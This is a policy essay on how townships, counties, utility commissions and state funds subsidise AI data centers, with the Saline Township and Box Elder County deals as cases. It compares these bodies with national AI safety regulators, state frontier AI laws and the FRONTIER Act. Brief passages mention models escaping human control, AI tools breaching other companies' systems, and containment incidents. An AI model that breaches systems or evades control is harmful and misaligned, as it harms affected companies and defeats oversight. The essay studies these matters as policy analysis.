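# Local Data Center Deals and National Authority over AI Safety

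## Who grants support to AI data centers, and what may they consider?

An AI data center is a building or campus of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Companies have long used data centers to store files and serve websites, but AI data centers depend on graphics processors, which cost more than ordinary processors and use several times as much electricity. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and companies that build them, such as OpenAI, are called frontier developers. Frontier AI risk is the chance that such a model causes large-scale harm, for example by helping someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or by escaping human control. Data centers matter to this risk because training a frontier model, or running one for millions of users, takes a great deal of computing capacity. In the United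 States, a company that wants to build an AI data center needs permission to use the land, a very large supply of electricity and, in practice, tax relief. Most of this support comes from townships, counties, state agencies and state utility regulators.

Each of these is a granting body, and anything of value it gives a project is a concession. The deal terms are the developer's promises in return and the penalties for breaking them. The laws that govern granting bodies concern land, tax, jobs and electricity rates.

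### The concessions and who decides them

The most expensive state concession is an exemption from sales tax and from use tax, which a state charges on goods that a buyer brings in from elsewhere. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska 2025), published by Good Jobs First, a Washington group that tracks business subsidies, describes how the exemption works. The legislature passes a statute that sets a minimum investment and, often, a minimum number of jobs. A company applies to a state agency, and once the agency certifies the project, the company buys its building materials, servers, cabling, cooling plant and backup generators free of these taxes. Operators replace servers every two to five years, so the company keeps saving for as long as the exemption lasts, which is usually decades and in six states has no end date. Legislators set most of the minimums when data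 centers were far smaller, and nearly every new project meets them. The minimum is $150 million and 50 well-paid jobs in Virginia, $250 million in Illinois, and as little as $2 million in parts of Maryland (Hong 2026, *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*). Certification typically removes the local share of the sales tax too, so cities and counties lose revenue without having a vote on the decision.

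Property tax is different because local governments make many of the decisions. A tax abatement reduces or cancels the tax for a set number of years. According to Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains*, Iowa and Montana wrote abatements into statewide law, while Indiana and Mississippi let their cities and counties offer special breaks in negotiations. Michigan leaves the vote to the township or city. According to Gardner (2026), in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*, legislators designed the state's local abatement long ago for manufacturers with large payrolls.

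Concessions on land and infrastructure are the least standardised. A county or development authority may assemble a site, sell it cheaply, or build the roads and water mains that serve it. In Utah, a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) sets up project areas and needs the county's consent when a deal includes private or public land. Developers can also pay for pipes or fire engines in return for approval.

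Zoning approval costs the government no money, but the other concessions are usually worthless without it. Zoning divides land into districts with permitted uses. Rezoning farmland for industrial use takes a vote of the township board, city council or county commission, under powers the state has delegated. Some rural land has no zoning, so the local government may have no vote.

The local electric utility negotiates the power contract with the data center, and the state utility commission then approves or rejects it. The federal government regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, but states regulate retail contracts between utilities and data centers. A large load, often defined as a customer that draws more than 20 megawatts, may need a special contract because the standard rate schedule was not designed for customers that large.

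### How much support, and what the figures miss

In spring 2026, 38 states offered a tax incentive specifically for data centers, according to *Data Centers Legislative Trends* (2026), a presentation from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Other counts range from 36 to 40, depending on what qualifies as an incentive. Georgia, Virginia and Texas each reported losing at least $1 billion a year to these incentives, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026), which covers an April report by Good Jobs First. Fourteen states published no figure for their losses: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah.

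Those numbers went out of date within months. A later Good Jobs First release, reproduced in AutoInformed's *Data Center Tax Abatements Threaten State Budgets and You*, put Georgia's projected loss for fiscal 2026 at $2.5 billion, Virginia's for fiscal 2025 at nearly $2 billion including local losses, and Texas's for fiscal 2026 at $1.3 billion. Ohio's loss rose from $555 million in 2024 to $1.6 billion in 2025. Indiana, one of the fourteen states that had not disclosed their losses in April, reported a total of $655 million, and Amazon received more than 83 percent of the 2025 benefit. State forecasts have been inaccurate. In February 2023 the Texas comptroller expected the exemption to cost about $130 million in fiscal 2025, but by January 2025 the estimate for that year had risen to $1 billion.

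States disclose the total value of data center incentives more often than the names of the companies that receive them. Only 11 of the 36 states that Good Jobs First examined identify the recipients, according to Forward Kentucky's *Most states don't disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds*. State records are therefore not enough to work out how much public money supports frontier developers in particular.

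The headline totals also omit most of what local governments and utilities give. LeRoy and Tarczynska exclude property-tax abatements, dedicated infrastructure and discounts on power rates, whose value utilities often keep secret. In Oregon, four technology companies received $616 million in property-tax abatements between 2016 and 2025. In other respects, the totals may overstate the net cost to governments. They do not subtract the taxes that data centers pay, and they assume that the same purchases would have happened without the exemption, which is doubtful for a company choosing between states. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* defends equipment exemptions as good tax policy rather than subsidies. *States diverge on data center tax incentives* (Leddy 2026) reports a calculation by tax attorney Mark Sommer that, in Kentucky, a 3 percent local tax on the electricity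 of one 650-megawatt center could more than double per-student funding in one of the state's smallest school districts.

Data centers also receive federal benefits, mostly through general tax rules that do not mention AI. Companies can deduct the full cost of servers and similar equipment in the first year, a rule that Congress made permanent in 2025. Data centers benefit indirectly from energy credits. In a March order, the Michigan Public Service Commission (2026) recorded the utility's statement that battery projects for Oracle and OpenAI's Michigan site would qualify for the federal 30 percent investment tax credit, with a further 10 percent expected for domestic content.

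States reacted to the rising cost in 2026. On May 27 Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio announced that the state's Tax Credit Authority would stop considering new exemption applications after its May meeting while the state studied the growth of data centers, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois ordered a pause on new incentive agreements from July 1. Governor Maura Healey of Massachusetts had her economic development office hold off on accepting applications and published a framework to protect public health, the environment and electricity customers. *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reports that legislators in at least 25 states proposed bills to repeal or restrict the subsidies and that eight states enacted such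 bills. It lists lost revenue, weak protection for communities, energy costs and environmental damage as reasons, but not the dangers of the AI models that run in the data centers.

### One deal from start to finish: Saline Township

Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, Michigan, has 2,277 residents and no industrial district. In 2025 Related Digital, a real-estate developer, asked the township to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data center that would cover about 250 of them. The township board voted four to one against the rezoning on September 10. Treasurer Jennifer Zink said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire and emergency services could not handle it. Two days later Related Digital and the landowners sued.

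They claimed exclusionary zoning. A local government in Michigan may not completely exclude a lawful, economically viable land use if suitable land exists and someone can show a need for the use. Saline Township had no industrial land, which made it vulnerable to this claim. Its attorney, Fred Lucas, called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" in an interview with Planet Detroit (2025), a local news site, and warned that a court could award large damages. Residents had heard about a $50 million judgment against a community in northern Michigan.

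The board met its lawyers in closed session for more than two hours and then approved a consent agreement, which is a settlement that a court enters as its own judgment. The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* reports that the vote was again four to one, with Zink now in favour and only Supervisor Jim Marion against. The county court received the judgment on October 15. Related Digital agreed to pay $4 million into a farmland trust, $2 million into a community fund and $8 million to local fire services. It also accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels and a ban on evaporative cooling, which uses a lot of water. It must repair neighbours' wells if the site dries them out, and provide a bond to pay for restoring the land if the center stands unused for five years. It may not enlarge the site or build its own power plant there.

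Oracle, OpenAI and Related Digital did not publicly announce the project until October 30, fifteen days after the court filing. The terms that bind the site therefore predate the public news of who would use it, though board members may have known privately.

DTE Electric, the regional utility, then applied on November 3 for approval to supply 1,383 megawatts to Green Chile Ventures, an Oracle subsidiary, under two special contracts. DTE asked the commission to decide *ex parte*, based on DTE's own filing and without a contested case, a trial-like procedure in which opponents can question witnesses. Michigan law allows this if the contract will not raise other customers' costs. The commission received more than 5,500 comments, and several lawmakers and residents' groups asked for a contested case. It approved the contracts with conditions on December 18.

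The conditions described in the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) all concern money and reliability. DTE must absorb any cost of serving the site that it cannot recover from Green Chile Ventures. If the grid runs short, DTE must cut the data center's power before anyone else's. The contract runs for at least 19 years. Green Chile Ventures must pay for at least 80 percent of its contracted demand whether or not it uses the power, and if it leaves early, it owes up to ten years of those minimum payments. It also pays for an equal capacity of battery storage. DTE estimated the net benefit to its other customers at about $300 million.

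Attorney General Dana Nessel objected that she could not judge any of this without the full contract, which DTE had filed with redactions (The Saline Post, *AG Nessel "Extremely Disappointed" by MPSC on DTE/Data Center Decision*). The commission's chair, Dan Scripps, answered that the commissioners had read all the redacted material (Planet Detroit, 2025). In March 2026 the commission refused to rehear the case. A neighbour also failed in her attempt to join the township's lawsuit, arguing that the board had not voted on the settlement in public. Planet Detroit reports that she and other residents had filed a separate suit in January.

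The property-tax abatement came last, though the township had already promised it in the consent judgment, at 50 percent for 12 years. By the summer of 2026 the project's stated value had grown from $4.8 billion to $43 billion. An abatement on the higher value would have been worth $147 million a year, $105 million of it at the expense of state and local education. On July 14 the board approved the abatement on only the original $4.8 billion. Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* estimates that this is worth under $20 million a year. The board also added a clawback, which lets the township recover the tax if the developer doesn't finish the project or the center doesn't operate for the full 12 years. Related Digital said it was examining whether the board's action was valid, so the amount of the abatement may change.

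The state exemption may be worth much more than the local one. A 2025 Michigan law lets a state board, the Michigan Strategic Fund, certify an "enterprise data center," which exempts its equipment from the 6 percent sales and use tax. Oracle's co-chief executive put the cost of the equipment at Saline at $30 billion to $40 billion, according to Planet Detroit (2026). The tax on that would be $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion, not counting replacement servers, while the township's abatement is worth less than $240 million over its full 12 years. It is unconfirmed whether the site holds a certificate, and the statute (Michigan Legislature, *General Sales Tax Act*) forbids the Fund to disclose anything that would identify a particular data center.

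It also links the two tax breaks. A certified center may take a property-tax benefit only if the affected local governments approve it by resolution. The center must also use municipal water. Under the settlement, the township will own the site's water system "for tax purposes," while the company will build it and pay for its upkeep. This arrangement may be meant to let a site with its own well meet the water requirement, though the reported terms do not explain what "for tax purposes" means.

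| Decision | Public body | Company on the other side | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement allowing the data center | Saline Township board, then the county circuit court | Related Digital and landowners | October 15, 2025 |
| Power supply and storage contracts | Michigan Public Service Commission | DTE Electric and Green Chile Ventures (Oracle) | December 18, 2025 |
| Property-tax abatement | Saline Township board | Oracle as applicant, Related Digital as developer | July 14, 2026 |
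| Sales and use tax exemption | Michigan Strategic Fund | Whichever company owns and operates the center | Unconfirmed |

The third column does not list OpenAI. Pitcock (2025), an Oracle vice president, writes in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* that Oracle will be the tenant and operator and that OpenAI is its customer. OpenAI took part in the public announcement, and its chief executive has called the site a "huge bet", but the reported settlement and power contracts bind other companies. If the township had wanted a promise about how OpenAI tests its models, it would have needed Related Digital to obtain one from Oracle, and Oracle to obtain one from OpenAI.

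The arrangement is common but not universal. Bryan County News' *OpenAI plans $20B data center in Effingham County* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself plans a $20 billion campus in the Georgia county. A county in that position can at least question the company that builds the models.

### Mandates, staff and information

Everything the township bargained for at Saline concerned the land and its neighbours, because its zoning power exists to regulate land use. Its board has five members, who hired lawyers for the lawsuit and also oversee matters such as the upkeep of cemeteries.

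The Michigan Strategic Fund's mandate is to promote investment and jobs, subject to environmental conditions. To qualify, a center needs $250 million of capital investment, which is well under 1 percent of Saline's latest valuation, and 30 new jobs at 150 percent of the regional median wage. It must also earn a recognised green-building certificate, buy clean energy equal to 90 percent of its forecast use, and avoid any rate that makes households subsidise it. The Fund has 120 days to issue its certificate or give written reasons for refusing, and it may hand the review to staff of the state's economic development corporation. If the Fund revokes its certificate within ten years, the company must repay all the tax it saved, with interest. This enforcement mechanism is stronger than those in many contracts, but none of the criteria concern AI.

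Evidence is mixed on whether such centers deliver the jobs. Hong cites a July 2026 Georgia Tech study in which employment rose about 3.5 percent after a data center opened, while wages and electricity prices each rose about 5 percent. Hong also reports that Brookings researchers found fewer jobs than the industry had advertised and no effect on wages.

Utility commissions have the most expertise of the bodies that grant support, but they decide the narrowest question. Their traditional standard is that rates must be just and reasonable. The Michigan Public Service Commission reviews a special contract for "reasonableness and prudence" and for its effect on other customers. Before the Saline hearing, it told the public that it has no authority over a data center's location, construction or water use. It has professional staff and can read confidential contracts, which describe megawatts, minimum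 bills and collateral.

None of these jobs requires expertise in judging what an AI model can do, and the applications would contain little information to help an expert do so. A data center is general-purpose equipment, and applicants cannot describe models that do not exist yet, such as those that will run at Saline in the tenth year of its 19-year power contract.

Secrecy further limits what officials consider. In many places they sign non-disclosure agreements that bar them from revealing a company's identity or plans during negotiations. Residents then learn of a project late, and outside experts cannot advise on a deal they have not heard of. In 2026, Minnesota legislators proposed banning such agreements for any project that receives a subsidy. At Saline, the secrecy came instead from the closed session, the redacted contract and the tax statute's confidentiality rule. Each has an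 ordinary justification in litigation strategy, trade secrets or taxpayer privacy.

### Why a refusal over AI dangers might fail in court

If a township board refused rezoning because it considered a frontier developer reckless, it would have to defend the refusal under state zoning law. The Saline case shows how difficult that is. The township gave conventional land-use reasons, the master plan and the fire service, and its own lawyers still advised against a trial. A refusal based on cyberattacks or biological weapons would be harder to defend. The data center itself would be a lawful use of the land. The harm would not arise from the parcel or fall on its neighbours in particular, so a developer would argue that it has nothing to do with land use. The township would also have no test results to prove that the danger was real, and the refusal would not prevent the harm, because the company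 could build elsewhere and train the same model.

A board might have a stronger case if it cited dangers at the site itself, such as the risk that the building becomes a target for sabotage, because local governments routinely deal with public safety. All of this is inference from the general rules. The reported disputes at Saline were about farmland, water, noise, power bills and procedure, and no judge there had to decide whether a board may consider the dangers of an AI model.

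The obstacle for a utility commission is jurisdiction. If a commission may not consider a data center's water use, it can hardly consider its software, and a court would probably set aside an order that tried. The one indirect route is through the commission's duty to protect other customers. If a national regulator someday forced a developer to stop running a model, the data center might stop buying power and leave those customers to pay for idle utility equipment. But the remedy available to commissions is a large termination payment, which Michigan has already used, and it protects customers without doing anything about the model.

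Governments can refuse subsidies more easily than permits. Nobody has a general right to a subsidy, and the governors who paused their states' programs in 2026 did so in a matter of weeks. Ohio's statute authorises its Tax Credit Authority to grant a full or partial exemption, which implies some discretion. Michigan's leaves less, since the Fund must answer an application with a certificate or with written reasons, and a reason outside the listed criteria would invite a challenge. Decisions on local abatements ordinarily allow the most discretion, but by July 2026 Saline Township had given up that discretion in the settlement. Tom Hammond, by then the township's supervisor, said that "to deny this and stop the development would be a violation."

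### Whether any deal contains a term on AI safety

The reported terms of the Saline Township settlement, power contracts and abatement do not require the operator to test models, report incidents, protect model files from theft or admit government evaluators. Neither do the criteria for Michigan's state exemption or the reported terms for Box Elder County, Utah. These two deals and one state statute are a small sample of a very large number of agreements, many of them confidential, so other counties may have included such requirements.

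People who want tougher deals are asking for better versions of the usual terms. The changes to subsidy law that CBPP lists from the 2026 sessions are caps, time limits, pauses, reporting of lost revenue and bans on non-disclosure agreements. Even the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, advises local governments in *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* to publish impact studies 90 days before a vote and to demand good jobs and local hiring.

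### Box Elder County and the national interest

Local officials sometimes invoke interests far beyond their boundaries. On May 4, 2026, all three Box Elder County commissioners voted for the Stratos Project, a data and energy campus backed by the celebrity investor Kevin O'Leary within a 40,000-acre project area north of the Great Salt Lake. The commission's chairman, Tyler Vincent, spoke of jobs, economic development and the facility's role in protecting national security, according to Deseret News' *Box Elder County commissioners OK controversial data center proposal* (2026).

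The national-security case for the project came to the county from the state. Governor Spencer Cox had defended AI data centers as a national-security obligation, and his office's *FAQ on Stratos Project* describes a campus for artificial intelligence, cloud computing and "mission-critical defense operations". The state authority that sponsored the project, MIDA, is the Military Installation Development Authority. The commissioners had no independent assessment of whether the campus would make the country safer, and no evident way to get one.

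It is also doubtful that national security decided the vote. Commissioner Lee Perry gave a different explanation in an interview for KUER's *Box Elder's commissioners felt their hands were tied* (2026). The land was private and unzoned, and the buyers had bought water rights with it. Perry said that if they had bypassed MIDA, they could have taken their plans to the county's building official, who would have had 21 days to respond and could have refused only if the plans were unsafe. He voted yes to get the county "a seat at the table". He had first heard of a firm deal around the end of March, although O'Leary had been talking to state officials since at least early January.

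The county's two resolutions gave MIDA consent to proceed and set up an agreement between the county and MIDA. The county obtained terms similar to Saline's: fire engines and ambulance services, payment of the build-out costs, and more tax than ordinary property tax would bring. Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder County approved the largest data center in the country* (2026) also reports a 55-decibel noise limit, height restrictions, dark-sky rules and protection for nearby farming. National security was among the reasons for approval, but none of the reported terms address it, not even by requiring the operator to secure the computers against foreign theft.

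So a county can weigh a national interest, at least when that interest supports approval and a higher government has already stated it. An applicant who gets a yes has no reason to sue over the grounds. A county that refused on national security grounds would face the burdens already described in court, and Box Elder County would not have had a zoning decision to make. When the county later imposed a 180-day moratorium on new data centers, from which Stratos is exempt, it gave an ordinary planning reason. Its land-use code had no standards for data centers or for the power plants that might serve them, according to the release quoted in FOX 13 News' *Box Elder County imposes 180-day moratorium on new data centers*.

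## Which public bodies deal with frontier AI risk, and what can they compel?

The Box Elder commissioners had no evident source of advice on the AI models that the campus might run. The federal office that works most closely with such models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests models and gives the results to the companies that build them. It has no legal authority over those companies and takes no part in land, power or tax decisions.

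### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is small, with about $15 million in funding for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The total is close to what Related Digital promised Saline Township in their settlement. CAISI's staff nonetheless has a strong reputation in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

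CAISI assesses models by agreement with their developers and reports back to them. No statute requires companies to take part or to fix what CAISI finds. CAISI's current duties aren't set out in statute either, so an administration can change them without Congress.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, the part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Testing continued, according to two people who spoke to Transformer, but state agencies and counties lost their most obvious way to read the results.

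In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI had little to do with the decision, though it seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. Transformer attributes the decision mainly to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The federal government can therefore force a developer to withdraw a model, but the officials who hold that power are free to ignore CAISI.

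### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Mythos, which has unusual hacking abilities, also prompted a new review process. President Trump had planned to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying parts of the order might hinder the American lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

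*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains how the signed version of the order works. Federal agencies had 60 days to design a classified test of a model's hacking ability and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. After that, the developer would release the model first to "trusted partners" chosen together with the government. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. It contains no penalty for refusing, although Levi and colleagues expect that companies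 may find it harder to win government contracts if they don't take part.

The order moved the lead on cyber risk away from CAISI. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), former White House science adviser Tess deBlanc-Knowles notes that CAISI had previously led the evaluation of models for national security risks. Developers may now be unsure which agency to deal with. CAISI probably still has a role, since it was reportedly in line for a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, and the order's tests do not cover biological weapons or loss of human control.

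On August 3 a White House official said that the administration had finalised its voluntary AI safety tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The testing framework was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

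The order lists state and local governments as possible recipients of defensive cybersecurity tools and of the covered models themselves, but gives them no part in the evaluation. Steven Tiell, another contributor to the Atlantic Council's collection of reactions, points out that they will have to act on assessments they cannot independently verify. A county considering a data center for a covered model would have no access to the model's score, and might have no way to learn that the model was covered.

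### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the same basic job as CAISI, with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. It has no regulatory powers, and developers submit models to it voluntarily. Its advantage is influence inside government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer notes that the documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI found more, but CAISI may have passed on findings that the companies did not publish.

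The European Union has gone further and put duties on frontier developers into law. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. Providers must document these models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. On the Act's original timetable, these duties apply from August 2, 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and tell a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

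Article 55 of the Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the "physical infrastructure" of a systemic-risk model. The data center is therefore a concern for the AI Office, at least for security against intruders. National and local planning authorities, not the AI Office, still decide where it is built.

A legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee that the regulator hears about them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes two incidents involving OpenAI, one at RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first and has not said whether it reported the second to the AI Office. LawAI blames this partly on uncertainty about which incidents the Act covers.

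China requires more of developers before release than any of these governments does. Its Cyberspace Administration makes them pass a safety evaluation and a political alignment check, according to Matt Petit in the Atlantic Council collection.

### Three state laws

In the United States, the firmest legal duties come from California, New York and Illinois. Their laws all apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place the most demanding duties on larger developers, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* summarises catastrophic risk under California's law as outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

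| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $3 million for repeats |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Ownership and business details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |

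Most of these terms come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The start dates are in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), which also reports that New York has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The audit rule is in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

California's attorney general sues for the fines, and its Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. New York's attorney general also sues for fines, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, oversees the developers. Illinois modelled its law closely on the other two, so its attorney general is the likely enforcer.

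Under these laws, states as well as national bodies oversee AI safety, and some of those states also promote data centers. In Illinois, the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity administers the data center tax exemption, and from 2027 other state officials will enforce safety duties against frontier developers. Governor Pritzker's pause on new incentive agreements began in the same month that SB 315 became law, but the two measures seem to have been separate. In New York, county industrial development agencies grant much of the tax relief, and the Department of Financial Services has no obvious reason to talk to them.

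No published rule appears to make these agencies work together. An official handling an incentive application could use the New York and Illinois filings to check whether the company behind a project had registered. But the filings describe an AI developer's ownership and business, and the applicant for a tax break is often a different company, as Oracle was at Saline, so the official would first have to know whose models the center would run.

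The overlap is also limited to a few states. Georgia, Texas and Michigan are not among the three states, although Georgia and Texas have two of the costliest data center exemptions. Virginia has enacted only a study of independent verification for AI. California's duties apply to the developer wherever its computers are, so they should still cover an OpenAI model running in Michigan, but the reports would go to California officials.

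### The bills in Congress

Several federal bills would give a national body some of the powers that CAISI lacks. They would also preempt, or displace, much of the state law just described. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December, and Congress returned to the subject the following summer.

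In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire private auditors licensed by CAISI, called independent verification organizations. The developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. In return, for three years, states and localities could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Laws of general application, common-law claims and rules on the use of AI would still apply.

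The three-year clause was the main point of dispute. Future of Privacy Forum expects it to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most, and warns that many other state laws do not separate development from use. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but a net loss as written, because it preempts so much state law. Supporters can reply that most of the displaced duties would reappear in federal law. That reply is weakest on incident reporting, where the draft allows 15 days and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Transformer reports that the clause all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress, and that the sponsors turned to advancing parts of the draft separately.

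One of those efforts is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June. It would put CAISI's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. It would also order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing for danger. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bypass CAISI and have the Energy Department conduct mandatory reviews of advanced AI.

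The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on July 23, goes further than the June draft in several respects. It shortens the incident deadline to 72 hours and adds a registry of large developers, as in New York and Illinois. It sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. The "large" tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development costs over three years, and the "very large" tier at $5 billion and $10 billion. Very large developers would need a licensed verification organization to assess at least every six months whether their safeguards are adequate.

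The bill's most novel provision is an emergency power for the commerce secretary to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days, renewable on new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. That would apparently prevent improvised decisions like those about Mythos and Fable, if officials justified them on that ground.

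The secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. The new office might also start out weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill gives the office no appropriation or special hiring authority, yet sets a 180-day deadline for its main regulations. The July text assigns no role to CAISI, which already has the testers.

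The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects than the draft's but has no end date. A state or "political subdivision", which includes counties and townships, could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. A court might have to decide whether the word "new" exempts duties already in force in California. The sponsors evidently think it does not, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for federal fines. Ordinary zoning, tax and electricity laws would be unaffected because they do not target AI developers, but it is less clear whether the Act would preempt a safety clause in a county's tax agreement.

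In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought a September committee vote on the bill and wanted to add language on containing models. He was responding to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On September 16, the House passed a bill that would make state utility regulators consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need, according to the Associated Press.

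### Whether the bills reach data center sites

Neither the Great American AI Act draft nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act gives a safety body a role in approving data centers. The draft mentions data centers mainly in studies it would order from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Separate studies would cover rules that burden AI infrastructure, the security of model files and data centers, and liquid cooling. These studies could inform Congress, but CAISI would not learn from them about a particular campus while a county was still negotiating over it.

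The FRONTIER Act's registry comes closer to collecting information about sites. A large developer would have to file its names, owners and contacts, and the addresses of its principal place of business and each of its U.S. offices. A data center is not ordinarily an office, and Oracle is the operator at Saline, so nothing on the July text's list would require OpenAI to mention Saline Township if it registered. Verification organizations would have a right of access to a very large developer's "systems", which might let them inspect security at a site, but their reports would cover the developer's safeguards and need not list its locations.

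An emergency order could still affect a data center directly, because it would bind both the developer and anyone who, knowing of the order, helps the developer carry on the forbidden activity. That could include a company like Oracle if it kept running a suspended model for its customer. The secretary could order the developer to stop the model without knowing where it ran. But the Commerce Department would need a list of sites to check that the computers had stopped, and the registry would not supply one.

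## Does it matter that these bodies are separate?

CAISI takes no part when a county negotiates over a data center, and neither would any body that Congress has considered creating. Someone worried about frontier AI risk could see this as a wasted opportunity, because the county is about to give a company something it badly wants and nobody asks for anything on AI safety in return.

1. A company that needs public support for a data center will accept conditions to get it, so whoever grants the support has bargaining power.
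2. Local and state granting bodies hold most of that power.
3. Those bodies cannot or will not use it to reduce frontier AI risk.
4. Nobody else can use it for that purpose.
5. So the public loses a chance to make frontier AI safer.

The conclusion needs all four premises. The weakest is the claim that nobody else can act.

### Whether support brings bargaining power, and to whom

A company accepts conditions only until another site looks better. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about AI risk but defends data centers against exaggerated environmental claims, argues in a 2026 essay that this happens quickly. He writes that other counties usually compete for a data center that one county has rejected, and his impression is that the big AI companies mostly move on instead of fighting. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) describes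 most deals as lopsided, with officials who fear missing out accepting the first offer or negotiating only minor changes.

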